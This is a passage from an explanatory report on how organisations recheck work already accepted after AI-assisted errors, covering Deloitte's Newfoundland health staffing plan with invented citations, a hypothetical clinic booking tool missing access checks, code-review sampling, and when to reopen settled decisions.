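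On 22 November The Independent, a Canadian news site, found the same kind of fault in a health care staffing plan Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that don't exist or don't appear to. The province had paid nearly $1.6 million for the 526-page plan and published it in May. Some citations credited real researchers with papers they hadn't written, as Fortune (2025) also reported.

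Outsiders therefore found both sets of errors. After the Australian case, Deloitte had good reason to check its other recent reports for governments, starting with those whose authors had used AI to find references. Checking whether a paper exists usually takes only a few minutes. The province also had reason to check, because journalists had recently found fabricated sources in another of its major reports, on education. Either Deloitte or the province could have checked the staffing plan before The Independent did.

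The province then asked Deloitte to review the plan. The firm promised to check every citation and report back (VOCM), but it was already standing by its conclusions (The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*). Three days later it announced a small number of corrections that wouldn't affect the findings. It said AI hadn't written the report and had only helped with a few citations (The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*).

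Deloitte's findings may be right, but correcting a reference list can't establish that. The plan cited one invented paper to support the claim that paying staff to stay saves money in the long run. Martha MacLeod, whom the plan named as a co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. A reviewer should remove the claim and see whether the recommendation still has enough support. The plan cited another invented paper to support the claim that the pandemic had increased stress among respiratory therapists. Hardly anyone would dispute that, so losing the paper probably changes nothing.

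It would also have been better to give the job to someone else, as Butler Snow did, because the firm that wrote the plan had its reputation and perhaps part of its fee at stake. An outside check seemed likely when the province's accounting regulator opened an investigation after a resident's complaint (The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*), but the regulator later said it wouldn't investigate, according to FIPA's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*.

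Correcting the plan doesn't correct the decisions officials based on it. The province should therefore list what it has approved since May on the basis of the four claims. In June it also chose Deloitte to review nurse staffing, with a report due the following spring. Checking that report's citations before accepting it would be much easier than having to reopen a second report later.

### Code that is already running

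Accepted code is often easier to recheck than a decision or a report, because the program can still be tested. Suppose a company has used an AI tool to build booking websites for 200 clinics. A patient at one clinic changes a number in a page's address and sees somebody else's appointment, because the code doesn't check whether the person requesting a record is allowed to see it.

The company can look for this fault without reading the code of all 200 sites. It can create two test patients on each site, log in as one and request the other's appointment. If 20 sites show the appointment, the company can start with those. It should then test whether one patient can change or cancel another's appointment, including on sites that passed the first test, because the tool may have left out that check there.

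The next step depends on who controls the sites. If the company runs them, it can repair them all that day. If it sold the tool to clinics that run their own sites, it must warn the clinics instead, and some won't respond, just as most people in Michigan didn't appeal. The tool's maker may be able to switch off the exposed pages until a clinic repairs them. This would inconvenience patients but is reasonable when strangers can read medical appointments. A repair also can't retrieve records already copied, so the clinics would need to search their access logs for requests that should have failed.

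After an outage, a company rechecking code that AI helped to write could start with changes that affect the part that failed, or that do the same kind of thing elsewhere. If 150 out of 2,000 changes fit that description and each takes half an hour to reread, this would take 75 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all of them. The company could then check a random sample of the rest to decide whether to continue.

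The review should include changes that people made to the same parts without AI, just as Michigan's included the cases that an investigator had seen. Without this comparison, the company can't tell whether AI is to blame. Serious faults in 10% of the AI-written changes would be alarming if only 2% of people's own changes had them, but not if 10% did. Reviewers should judge both kinds without knowing which is which.

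Changing code that works is also risky because repairs often introduce new faults, as the patch records showed. Reviewers should usually leave awkward but harmless code alone and fix only faults that could do real damage.

### How far the searches went

| Case | Who raised the problem | What was rechecked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Claimants, their lawyers and politicians | All 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed | 70% reversed | Two years after computer-only decisions ended |
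| Dutch probation | The inspectorate | No individual cases, only a simulation | Wrong category in about 21% (any offence) and 6% (violent) | Seven months from warning to pause |
| Massachusetts | A teacher | The affected essays and some random batches | About 1,400 rescored | About three weeks |
| Butler Snow | The opposing lawyers | Every citation in 330 filings | No more invented cases | 18 days |
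| Deloitte in Canada | Journalists | All citations, by Deloitte itself | At least four false citations before the review | Six months from publication to discovery |

In all five cases, someone outside the responsible organisation raised the problem first. Failures that outsiders expose are much more likely to leave a public record than those an organisation finds itself. A consulting firm that catches an invented source before delivering a report has nothing to announce, and one that quietly corrects an old report may never make the news. These cases therefore can't show how often accepted work is wrong or who usually finds the errors.

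Comparisons within a case are more reliable. Michigan's overall reversal rate fell from 93% to 70% as the review widened, but the number of people it helped more than doubled. A wider search can therefore be worthwhile even if it finds fewer errors per item checked. However, an organisation can't know in advance whether widening its search will find anything. Butler Snow went from checking nine filings to 330 without finding anything.

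The time a full review takes for each error it finds depends heavily on how common the errors are. If a Michigan official had needed an hour to review each case, the whole job would have taken about 63,000 hours, or 1.4 hours for each finding reversed. If a teacher had needed five minutes to rescore an essay, rescoring all 750,000 in Massachusetts would also have taken about 63,000 hours, but that would have been 45 hours for each score corrected. A full review was clearly justified in Michigan, where each error could cost someone their wages. In Massachusetts, it made more sense to find out what the misscored essays had in common and rescore every essay that shared it.

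### Reopening settled decisions

There are good reasons not to reopen decisions lightly. People make plans based on them, evidence gets harder to find, and rereading old cases takes staff time away from new ones. If an authority could change a decision whenever it improved its software, people couldn't rely on its decisions.

These reasons are much weaker when the correction helps the person affected. People falsely accused of fraud in Michigan had made no plans that depended on the accusation standing. The authority also made the error and has the records needed to find the other wrong decisions, so it should reverse them without requiring an application. Asking people to apply would save work, but it would leave out those who have moved, don't trust the authority, or don't know the decision was wrong.

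Corrections that would harm the person affected need more caution. If the Dutch service finds that it scored someone's risk too low in 2020, it would be unfair to make a completed sentence harsher because of a programmer's mistake. But if the person is still in prison and a decision about release is coming up, the officer should use the correct score. Similarly, a pupil who received one point too many in July can reasonably get a lower final score in autumn, but a college shouldn't withdraw a place it offered two years earlier.

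An authority's own review can also miss errors that only the affected person can point out. Michigan's agency noted that people who appeal often bring facts it hasn't seen. In the wider review, its staff confirmed about 18,700 findings of fraud, and some may have been wrong for reasons that weren't in the file. A letter to these people explaining the fault and offering a new chance to appeal would have been a useful addition to the review.

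The hospital would need both methods. Its pharmacists can correct the summaries without asking anyone, but they should also write to the patients whose treatment may have been affected. A letter can't undo the effects of ibuprofen that a patient took in March against a doctor's advice, but if that patient later develops a stomach ulcer, it will help the next doctor to know about the mistake.
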